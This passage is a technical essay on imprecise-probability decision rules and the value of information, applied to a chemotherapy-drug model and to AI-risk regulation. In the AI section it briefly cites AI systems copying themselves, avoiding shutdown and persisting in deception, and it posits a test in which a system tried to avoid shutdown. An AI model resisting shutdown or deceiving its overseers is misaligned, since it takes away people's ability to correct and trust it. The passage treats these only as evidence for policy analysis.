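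Iskandar distinguishes the two quantities that these examples compare. The first, the value under a stated rule, is how much the rule's own score improves when the agent can base its choice on the evidence. For Gamma-maximin, this is the best guarantee with the evidence minus the best guarantee without it. The second, the range of values, shows how much the usual answer depends on which function an analyst happened to choose.

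Iskandar shows that a cautious rule's value for perfect information, which is evidence that would reveal the actual state, need not be one end of the range. Suppose one option yields 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and another does the reverse. The agent knows nothing about the probability p of state 1, so its credal set contains every value from 0 to 1.

With perfect information, the agent gets 1 in either state. Without it, the better option under a given p is worth |2p − 1|, so the information is worth 1 − |2p − 1|. This ranges from 0, when p is 0 or 1, to 1, when p is 0.5. But under Gamma-maximin both options score −1, because each is worth −1 under some p. The information's value under the rule is therefore 1 − (−1) = 2, twice the highest value in the range.

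An agent who follows Gamma-maximin here would pay 1.9 for the information and end up with −0.9 for certain. The agent prefers this to an option that might be worth −1, even though under every function one of the two options is worth at least 0. This happens because the rule scores each option under a different function.

Tossing a coin between the options guarantees 0, which reduces the value under Gamma-maximin to 1, the top of the range. Iskandar proves more generally that the value of perfect information under Gamma-maximin cannot exceed the top of the range if the agent may randomize. The argument also works for imperfect tests if the agent can mix plans freely and the credal set is convex and includes its boundary. The best guarantee without the evidence then equals the lowest value of N(P), reached at some function P*, and the best guarantee with the evidence is at most W(P*). The evidence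 therefore raises the guarantee by at most W(P*) − N(P*), which is the ordinary value under P* and so lies within the range.

Iskandar does not include random mixtures unless the analyst lists them as options. The application is health economics, where the options are particular treatments and a health service often cannot choose between them at random. Without mixtures, the value can be above the range. Iskandar proves that the Gamma-maximin value of perfect information is never below the bottom of the range, with or without mixtures.

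### Finding the ends of the range

An analyst often builds a credal set from a few probability functions and their mixtures. Iskandar shows that calculating the value of perfect information under only those few functions gives the correct lowest value for the set but may underestimate the highest.

The value of perfect information under P equals the smallest expected shortfall of any option, where the shortfall is the difference between the option's payoff and the best payoff in the actual state. Each option's expected shortfall is linear in the probabilities, so the smallest of them is a concave function. Its lowest value is therefore at a corner of the credal set, but its highest may be anywhere in the set. In the three-option example, perfect information is worth p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, which is 0.25 at both ends of the credal set and 0.5 in the middle. A single linear program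 finds the highest value.

Iskandar also shows how an analyst can calculate an upper bound on the range's width in advance. The analyst finds the difference between each option's largest and smallest shortfalls across the states, then multiplies the largest of these differences by the greatest disagreement between any two functions about the probability of an event. The width is at most this product. In the three-option example, the bound is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the actual width is 0.25.

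An analyst who checks only the corners can miss all the value of imperfect evidence. The 60% test is worth nothing at p = 0.25 or p = 0.75, since the agent would take the same option after either result, but it is worth 0.10 at p = 0.5. In Iskandar's example, the agent may accept or decline a bet after seeing one of two equally likely signals. After the first signal the bet wins 1 or loses 2, and after the second it wins 3 or loses 1. The probability of losing is t after either signal, and t can be anything from 0 to 1. The signal is worth nothing at t = 0, where the agent always bets, or at t = 1, where it never does. At t = 4/7 it is worth 5/14, or about 0.36.

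If the same option is best without the evidence under every function in the set, however, the highest value is at a corner. For the agent whose range for state 1 was 0.6 to 0.7, for example, the 80% test was worth most at p = 0.6.

### When the value cannot be negative

Iskandar proves that evidence never has negative value under Gamma-maximin if the agent's plans may ignore the result, because taking the same option whatever the result guarantees as much as taking it without the evidence.

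The condition matters in another of Iskandar's examples, where the agent can bet or decline after seeing a signal that is either 0 or 1. The bet wins 1 if the signal matches a hidden state and loses 1 if it does not. The credal set consists of a function certain of a match, a function certain of a mismatch, and their mixtures. Declining guarantees 0. If the agent has to bet after one signal and decline after the other, it loses 1 half the time under the function certain of a mismatch. Its best guarantee then falls from 0 to −0.5, so the free signal has a value of −0.5.

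Evidence can also have negative value when the agent chooses step by step, as in Bradley and Steele's urn case. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) gives a condition that prevents this. The evidence bears on one quantity, for which the agent has precise probabilities, and leaves a second quantity uncertain. If the agent's uncertainty about the second quantity can be specified separately for each value of the first, then more informative evidence is never worth less to an agent who applies the worst-case rule after each result. Lim proves this whether or not the agent can randomize.

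The urn case fails the condition because the urns hold ten black marbles between them, which links their contents. If the contents were unrelated, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1 before the agent learned which urn was used. An agent following gamma-maximin would then decline the bet with or without the information, so learning which urn was used would do no harm.

### A treatment for the side effects of chemotherapy

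Iskandar, who works for the medical device company Medtronic, applies both quantities to a standard test problem in health economics. A health service must choose between standard care and a drug that makes patients with side effects from chemotherapy less likely to need hospital admission. The model measures the health benefit in quality-adjusted life years (each equal to a year of life in full health), multiplies it by £20,000 and subtracts the costs.

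The credal set reflects disagreement about the evidence. The model allows three readings of the evidence on the drug's effect: the trial alone, a pooled estimate, and a conservative reading that gives the evidence less weight. It also allows two sources for the risk of going into hospital and two for the risk of dying there. Combining these gives twelve probability functions, and the credal set contains all their mixtures. One of the twelve is the reference function that an ordinary analysis would use.

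| Calculation | Value of perfect information per patient |
|---|---|
| Reference function | £329 |
| Lowest value in the credal set | £84 |
| Highest value among the twelve functions | £349 |
| Highest value in the credal set | £514 |
| Gamma-maximin | £189 |

Under the reference function, the drug is better than standard care by about £150 per patient. It is also better under the function based on the trial alone, but standard care is better under the conservative reading. The preferred treatment therefore changes within the credal set, and both treatments are E-admissible. The value of perfect information is highest at a mixture that gives a weight of 0.37 to the trial-only function and 0.63 to the conservative one, where the two treatments are equally good.

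The highest value depends on whether the mixtures belong in the credal set. If the analyst considers only the twelve functions serious possibilities, that value is £349 instead of £514. E-admissibility would then rule out buying the information at £400 per patient, whereas including the mixtures makes the purchase optional. An analyst who includes them should be able to explain why a compromise between two readings of the evidence is itself a reasonable reading.

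Iskandar compares the range with three possible prices and calls the conclusion robust when the whole range is on one side of the price. This gives the same verdicts as E-admissibility:

| Price per patient | Reference function | Gamma-maximin | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | buy | buy | must buy |
| £250 | buy | do not buy | may buy or not |
| £800 | do not buy | do not buy | must not buy |

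An ordinary analysis is most misleading when the information is priced at £250. Under that analysis the information is worth £79 more than its price, which favours buying it, but under other functions in the set it is worth as little as £84.

### Reading the range against a research budget

A research budget is a total, so the first step is to divide it by the number of patients who would benefit, or to multiply the range by that number. *The Cost-Effectiveness and Value of Information of Three Influenza Vaccination Dosing Strategies* notes that information gained about the treatment of one patient can help treat others. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money*, a study of HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, multiplies the value per patient by an estimated 1.6 million people and recommends considering further research if the total exceeds the cost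 of that research.

Suppose the answer to the chemotherapy question would guide the treatment of 10,000 patients. Perfect information would then be worth between £840,000 and £5.14 million, and £1.89 million under Gamma-maximin. A budget of £2.5 million, or £250 per patient, falls within that range.

No real study gives perfect information, and none can be worth more than perfect information under the same probability function. The health service can therefore reject a study that costs more than £514 per patient, the top of the range, without calculating what it would show. But a study that costs less than £84 per patient, the bottom of the range, may still not be worth buying, because the study itself may be worth less than that. To conclude that the service must pay for a study, the analyst needs the lowest value of that study.

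Iskandar estimates the value of trials of different sizes under the reference function. A trial with 20 patients in each group is worth £97 per future patient, one with 150 is worth £243, and one with 2,000 is worth £320. The first 130 extra patients per group therefore add £146, while the next 1,850 add only £77. *Potential Cost-Effectiveness of Maternal Influenza Immunisation in Low-Income Countries* found a similar levelling off for studies of a vaccine's effect on preterm birth. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) proves that, for an agent who judges whole plans by their worst case, each further unit of information adds no more value than the one before, given the paper's measure of the amount of information.

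Across the twelve functions, the value of the largest chemotherapy trial ranges from £78 to £339. The true range may be wider, because a trial's highest and lowest values need not occur at the corners of the credal set. If the trial cost £60 per patient, it would be worth buying under all twelve functions, but the analyst would still have to search the mixtures before concluding that E-admissibility requires it.

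The range also depends on how much the health service will pay for each unit of health benefit. In the study of maternal vaccination, the value of information peaked when the service would pay about $100 to $125 per unit. At around $100, doing nothing was the best option in the model, but further evidence could have changed that decision. If people disagree about how much to pay per unit, the analyst should repeat the calculation for several prices.

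When the budget falls within the range, the calculation doesn't settle whether to fund the study, and there is no special reason to use the midpoint. The agent can apply a second rule, such as Gamma-maximin, which would reject the £2.5 million study. It can also look for the assumption that makes the functions disagree. In the chemotherapy model, the clearest disagreement over treatment is between the trial-only and conservative readings of the drug's effect, so a review of how far to trust the existing trial might be worth funding before a large new trial.

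An agent choosing between two studies should compare them under each function separately, because one can be better under every function even when their ranges of value overlap. Suppose the agent in the three-option example can buy the 80% test for 0.10 or the 70% test for 0.06. After subtracting the price, the 80% test is worth between −0.05 and 0.20, and the 70% test between −0.06 and 0.14. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the 80% test is better under every function, by between 0.01 and 0.06. The agent may buy neither, since f is better than both when p is above 0.7, but it should not buy the 70% test.

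## Evidence about AI risk that leaves several policies permissible

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe differ enough to support very different policies. A government that doesn't want to rely on one expert could use a credal set that covers the range of their estimates. Several policies may then be permissible, and the government needs to know what evidence would rule out any of them.

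### How far apart the experts are

More than 100 AI experts contributed to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. One of the risks it covers is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*, the report cautions that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

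The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalist forecasters with unusually good records). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. These figures cover all the panel's questions, not only those about catastrophe. Only the disagreement suggests a wide credal set, because an expert who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance is uncertain about what will happen but may have a precise probability.

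The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel from May 19 to June 10, 2026, about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert forecast is a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 10%. These medians don't show how far apart individual experts are. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether deaths would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected earlier warning events to prompt protective measures.

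Experts and superforecasters disagree less about smaller harms. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) cites a much larger gap. In a 2023 study, sceptics and people concerned about AI gave estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe that differed by a factor of 250. The organisers had chosen the two groups because they disagreed.

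### The search for evidence that would settle the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The 22 participants were eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and eleven concerned domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants.

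For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

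The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most. Most had to be answerable by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if a group found this, and the concerned participants would worry less if none did. Even so, the participants' forecasts implied that one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

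Evidence from the next few years may have little effect because the groups disagreed mostly about what would happen later. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%.

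The Institute also studied how to write more informative forecasting questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their forecasts. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

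They still did not resolve much. The best question asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. On average, its answer would remove about 6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with about 0.3% for the best question from the websites. These figures are rough because they come from only eight people making quick guesses about remote events.

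The measure that McCaslin and her co-authors call the value of information is how much a forecaster expects to change a belief after learning the answer to a question. It doesn't account for whether that change would affect a choice, so a question can score well even if every answer would lead to the same policy.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasting on the day the study came out. Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers in 2030. Lohn reports that researchers behind the earlier studies have since called for giving more weight to alternatives to single probabilities.

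### Three policies with assumed payoffs

No published study appears to apply E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance or Gamma-maximin to evidence about AI risk. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses credal sets to analyse regulation, but it studies which gambles are acceptable in the worst case. Lohn recommends describing AI risk with two numbers instead of one, but does not apply a decision rule to them. An invented case can still show how evidence changes which options the four rules permit.

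Suppose a government can let AI development continue, require developers to have licences, or impose a pause. Let p be the probability that AI development is heading for a catastrophe. If it is, continuing has a utility of −100. Licensing lowers utility by 1 whatever happens and reduces the loss from a catastrophe to 40. A pause lowers utility by 5 and reduces the loss to 10. The government's credal set contains every value of p from 0.1% to 20%.

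| Policy | Expected utility | At p = 0.1% | At p = 20% | Best of the three when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −100p | −0.10 | −20.00 | below 1.7% |
| License | −1 − 40p | −1.04 | −9.00 | 1.7% to 13.3% |
| Pause | −5 − 10p | −5.01 | −7.00 | above 13.3% |

All these numbers are assumptions, not forecasts. The range for p roughly matches the interval between the two groups' final medians in the adversarial collaboration, but the values assigned to the policies' outcomes are invented. Each policy is best for some value of p in the range, so all three are E-admissible, and therefore also permissible under maximality and interval dominance. Gamma-maximin selects the pause, which guarantees −7.

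Now suppose the government receives evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. This evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 3 under every function in the set. The range moves to 0.3%–42.9%, which still includes values below 1.7%, where continuing is best, so all three policies remain E-admissible.

To exclude continuing, the evidence has to persuade even the most sceptical member of the set. That member starts with odds of 1 to 999, and licensing becomes better than continuing once the odds exceed 1 to 59. The evidence must therefore have a strength of more than

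(1/59) ÷ (1/999) = 999/59 ≈ 16.9,

or about 17 to 1. Licensing and the pause would both still be permissible, and only evidence of about 154 to 1 would leave the pause alone. Interval dominance wouldn't exclude continuing until the evidence reached about 173 to 1, because it compares continuing at the lowest p with the pause at the highest.

Much weaker evidence for safety can exclude a policy. If the evidence favors safety by 3 to 1, the range falls to 0.03%–7.7%. Licensing is then better than the pause under every function, so E-admissibility and maximality exclude the pause. Interval dominance does too, because licensing is worth at least −4.08 and the pause at most −5.00. The gamma-maximin choice changes from the pause to licensing.

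| Evidence | Range of p | E-admissible policies | Gamma-maximin | Forecaster who starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% to 20% | continue, license, pause | pause | license |
| 3 to 1 for danger | 0.3% to 42.9% | continue, license, pause | pause | pause |
| 17 to 1 for danger | 1.67% to 81% | license, pause | pause | pause |
| 3 to 1 for safety | 0.03% to 7.7% | continue, license | license | license |

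Evidence for danger has to be much stronger than evidence for safety to narrow the options because of where the range of probabilities starts and ends. The highest initial probability in the set is 20%, not far above the 13.3% at which licensing and the pause are equally good. Evidence for safety needs a strength of only about 1.6 to 1 to bring it below 13.3%. If the range had run from 1% to 60%, the asymmetry would have been reversed.

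The table also includes a forecaster with a single probability of exactly 5%. This forecaster first recommends licensing, which is worth −3, over continuing, worth −5, and the pause, worth −5.5. After evidence that favors danger by 3 to 1, the probability rises to 13.6% and the forecaster recommends the pause instead. The same evidence doesn't exclude any of the government's policies.

The forecaster's new recommendation is very sensitive to the starting probability of an AI catastrophe. At 13.6%, the pause is better than licensing by only 0.09. Someone who had started at 4.8% instead of 5% would have ended at 13.1% and still recommended licensing. Few people could defend choosing 5% over 4.8%.

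### Evidence whose strength is uncertain

With AI, people often also disagree about how strong the evidence is, whereas the case so far has assumed that they agree. Lohn mentions evidence that deceptive behaviour persists in AI models 85% of the time, and notes that experts still don't know when a model would begin to deceive or how society would respond. Two people could accept such a result and draw different conclusions about catastrophe.

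Suppose a developer reports that its AI system tried to avoid shutdown during a test. This could be a sign of danger, or a sign that developers look for problems and disclose them. The government can't say which interpretation is right, so it allows any likelihood ratio from 0.5 to 5, meaning the report could be anywhere from half as likely to five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

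The credal set must now cover every combination of a starting probability and a likelihood ratio. Halving the lowest odds and multiplying the highest by 5 widens the range from 0.1%–20% to 0.05%–55.6%. All three policies remain E-admissible, and the pause is still the Gamma-maximin choice.

Hearing no such report would also widen the range, so this is a case of dilation. Suppose the report has a probability of 0.1 if no catastrophe is coming and anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 if one is. The absence of a report then has a likelihood ratio between 0.5/0.9 and 0.95/0.9, or about 0.56 to 1.06, and the range becomes about 0.06%–20.9%.

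This can also happen to a forecaster who starts with a single probability. Someone who starts at 5% and accepts the same uncertainty about the report ends up with a range of 2.6%–20.8%. Licensing and the pause are then both permissible, whereas only licensing was before.

The government could learn more from the same report by researching what such reports mean. If research showed that the likelihood ratio was between 0.5 and 0.6, the highest probability in the range would fall to 13.0%, ruling out the pause. The report would rule out continuing only if the lowest likelihood ratio were above 17. Comparing shutdown tests with how systems later behave in use might be more helpful than running another test that people interpret differently.

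### What could separate the policies

Stronger evidence about p is one way to shorten the list. Weak pieces of evidence can add up, as with repeated runs of the 60% test. Three independent pieces that each favor danger by 3 to 1 would together favor it by 27 to 1, which is strong enough to exclude continuing. But tests of AI systems often share methods and assumptions, and a flaw in a shared method would affect all the results. Three such tests could together be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

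The panel's forecasts give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from the next few years could be. Suppose one forecaster held both of the median experts' figures, 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. The odds after rapid progress would be 5.4 times the odds after slow progress, so if the forecaster's present figure is between the two, learning that progress was rapid can't multiply the odds by more than 5.4. If the government read the news the same way, news of rapid progress would not be enough to exclude continuing, but news of slow progress could exclude the pause, since that takes evidence of only about 1.6 to 1.

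The collaboration's crux also looks too weak to rule out any policy, because moving either end of the government's range inwards by 1.2 percentage points, to 1.3% or 18.8%, would leave all three permissible.

Evidence about the policies could narrow the options further. The government assumed that licensing would reduce the loss from a catastrophe to 40. If a trial or another country's experience showed that licensing would reduce it to less than 30, licensing would be better than the pause at every p up to 20%. The pause would then no longer be permissible under E-admissibility or maximality, even though no one's view of how dangerous AI is had changed.

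Evidence that licensing works badly could instead remove it from the permissible set. If licensing left a loss of more than 82, then at every value of p either continuing or pausing would be better, and licensing would not be E-admissible. Under maximality, it would remain permissible until the loss rose above 95. People who disagree about p might agree more easily on this kind of evidence, since they can accept that a licensing scheme has failed without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

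The government could also design a better policy. Suppose a new licensing scheme lets a regulator halt individual projects, costs 2, and reduces the loss from a catastrophe to 20. The scheme is worth −2 − 20p, which is better than the pause whenever p is below 30%, so the pause is excluded without any new evidence. Gamma-maximin now selects the new scheme, which guarantees at least −6. Three policies are still permissible, because the new scheme is best above 5% and ordinary licensing is best between 1.7% and 5%. If the government then received 3 to 1 evidence for danger, the top of the range would rise to 42.9% and the pause would be permissible again.

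A second-stage criterion could choose among the permissible policies, though it adds no information. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) considers rules that never return more than a fixed number of options, and asks whether they return only maximal ones. With a limit of one, the government's choice depends on the criterion it uses to fill the single place:

| Criterion | No evidence | After 3 to 1 for danger |
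|---|---|---|
| Levi's security test | pause | pause |
| Smallest worst regret | license | pause |

Levi's test selects the pause because its worst payoff is −15, compared with −41 for licensing and −100 for continuing. Before the evidence, licensing is never more than 2 worse than the best policy, while the pause can be 4.91 worse. After the evidence, licensing can be as much as 8.86 worse, and the pause becomes the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A government that minimizes worst-case regret would therefore change its decision, even though the evidence excluded no policy.

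Jansen and colleagues' maximal extent criterion would favour licensing at the start, because licensing is best over 11.7 percentage points of the range, compared with 6.7 for the pause and 1.6 for continuing. The order changes if we measure the range in odds, which rise by a factor of 17 where continuing is best, 9 where licensing is best and 1.6 where the pause is best. Since evidence multiplies odds, the odds scale shows how hard it is to exclude continuing, but it is no better than the probability scale as a reason for choosing a policy.

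### Whether a wide credal set permits too much

Evidence that favors danger 3 to 1 excludes none of the three policies, which may frustrate anyone who wants guidance. If the government widened its range to every p strictly between 0 and 1, no finite amount of evidence about p would exclude a policy, and an official could defend whichever one they already preferred.

Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds this kind of problem for people who rank causes by their effects on the long-term future. The indirect effects of what we do now could be extremely important, and we have almost no idea what they will be. If we represent this uncertainty with a credal set and apply maximality, many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed are hard to defend. Mogensen concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that fits a concern for the long-term future, takes our uncertainty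 seriously and also supports those priorities.

The three-policy case is easier than Mogensen's because each policy works in the same direction under every function in the set, so a higher p always counts in favour of the pause. Suppose instead that the government doesn't know whether a pause would make a catastrophe better or worse, perhaps because development might move to less careful countries. The loss under a pause could be anything from 10 to 110. Evidence for danger could still exclude continuing, since licensing would become better under every function. But no amount of such evidence could exclude licensing, because under some functions in the set a pause makes a catastrophe worse. To choose between licensing and the pause, the government would need evidence about what a pause does.

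*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* defends maximality against the complaint that it gives too little guidance. On this view, each probability function in the set is one way of representing the same limited information. No function is better supported than another, and the number of functions that favour an option is irrelevant. If the functions disagree about which of two options is better, the agent's information doesn't favour either, so a rule that picked one anyway would require knowledge the agent doesn't have.

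We can measure how much knowledge a narrower range would claim. The lower end of the government's range determines how strong the evidence must be to exclude continuing:

| Lowest probability in the set | Strength of evidence needed to exclude continuing |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 169 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 17 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.7 to 1 |

If the government raised the lower end of its range from 0.1% to 1%, 3 to 1 evidence for danger would rule out continuing. But 10 to 1 evidence for danger would raise the lower end by the same amount. A government that raised it just to get a clearer answer would be acting as though it had evidence it had not collected.

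The same reasoning applies to widening the range. Lowering the bottom end from 0.1% to 0.01% makes continuing ten times as hard to exclude, and it may not be enough that somebody holds that forecast. Under maximality, a single function in the set can keep an option permissible, even if that function is poorly supported. A critic might therefore want to leave out the least credible functions. That is reasonable if the government can explain why they are less credible. If it can't, the defence of maximality seems right, because any cut-off would be arbitrary and would decide the policy.

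Forecasters' past accuracy might be a reason to favor one group's forecasts. Superforecasters have good records on short-term questions, but accuracy about elections may be weak evidence of accuracy about AI in 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the questions that resolve in 2030 will show which group forecast the earlier period better, and leave open how much that should change anyone's view of the risk by 2100. A government could reasonably give the more accurate group more attention, but it would need a further argument to discard the other group's forecasts.

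How we combine forecasts also affects which policies are permissible. Lohn uses two numbers. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. For example, we might have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could have stars too.

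Lohn then considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The combined figures depend on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on how the analyst treats conflict between them. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially when they combine conflicting evidence. If the government nevertheless uses them as the ends of its range for p, the results are:

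| What the remainder means | Treatment of conflict | Belief to Plausibility | E-admissible policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | there is none | 32% to 100% | pause |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | shared out in proportion (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | license |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | counted as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% to 32% | license, pause |

The first two rows differ only in what the experts meant, and a follow-up question could settle that. Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. In this case, the answers could exclude a policy without any new research on AI.
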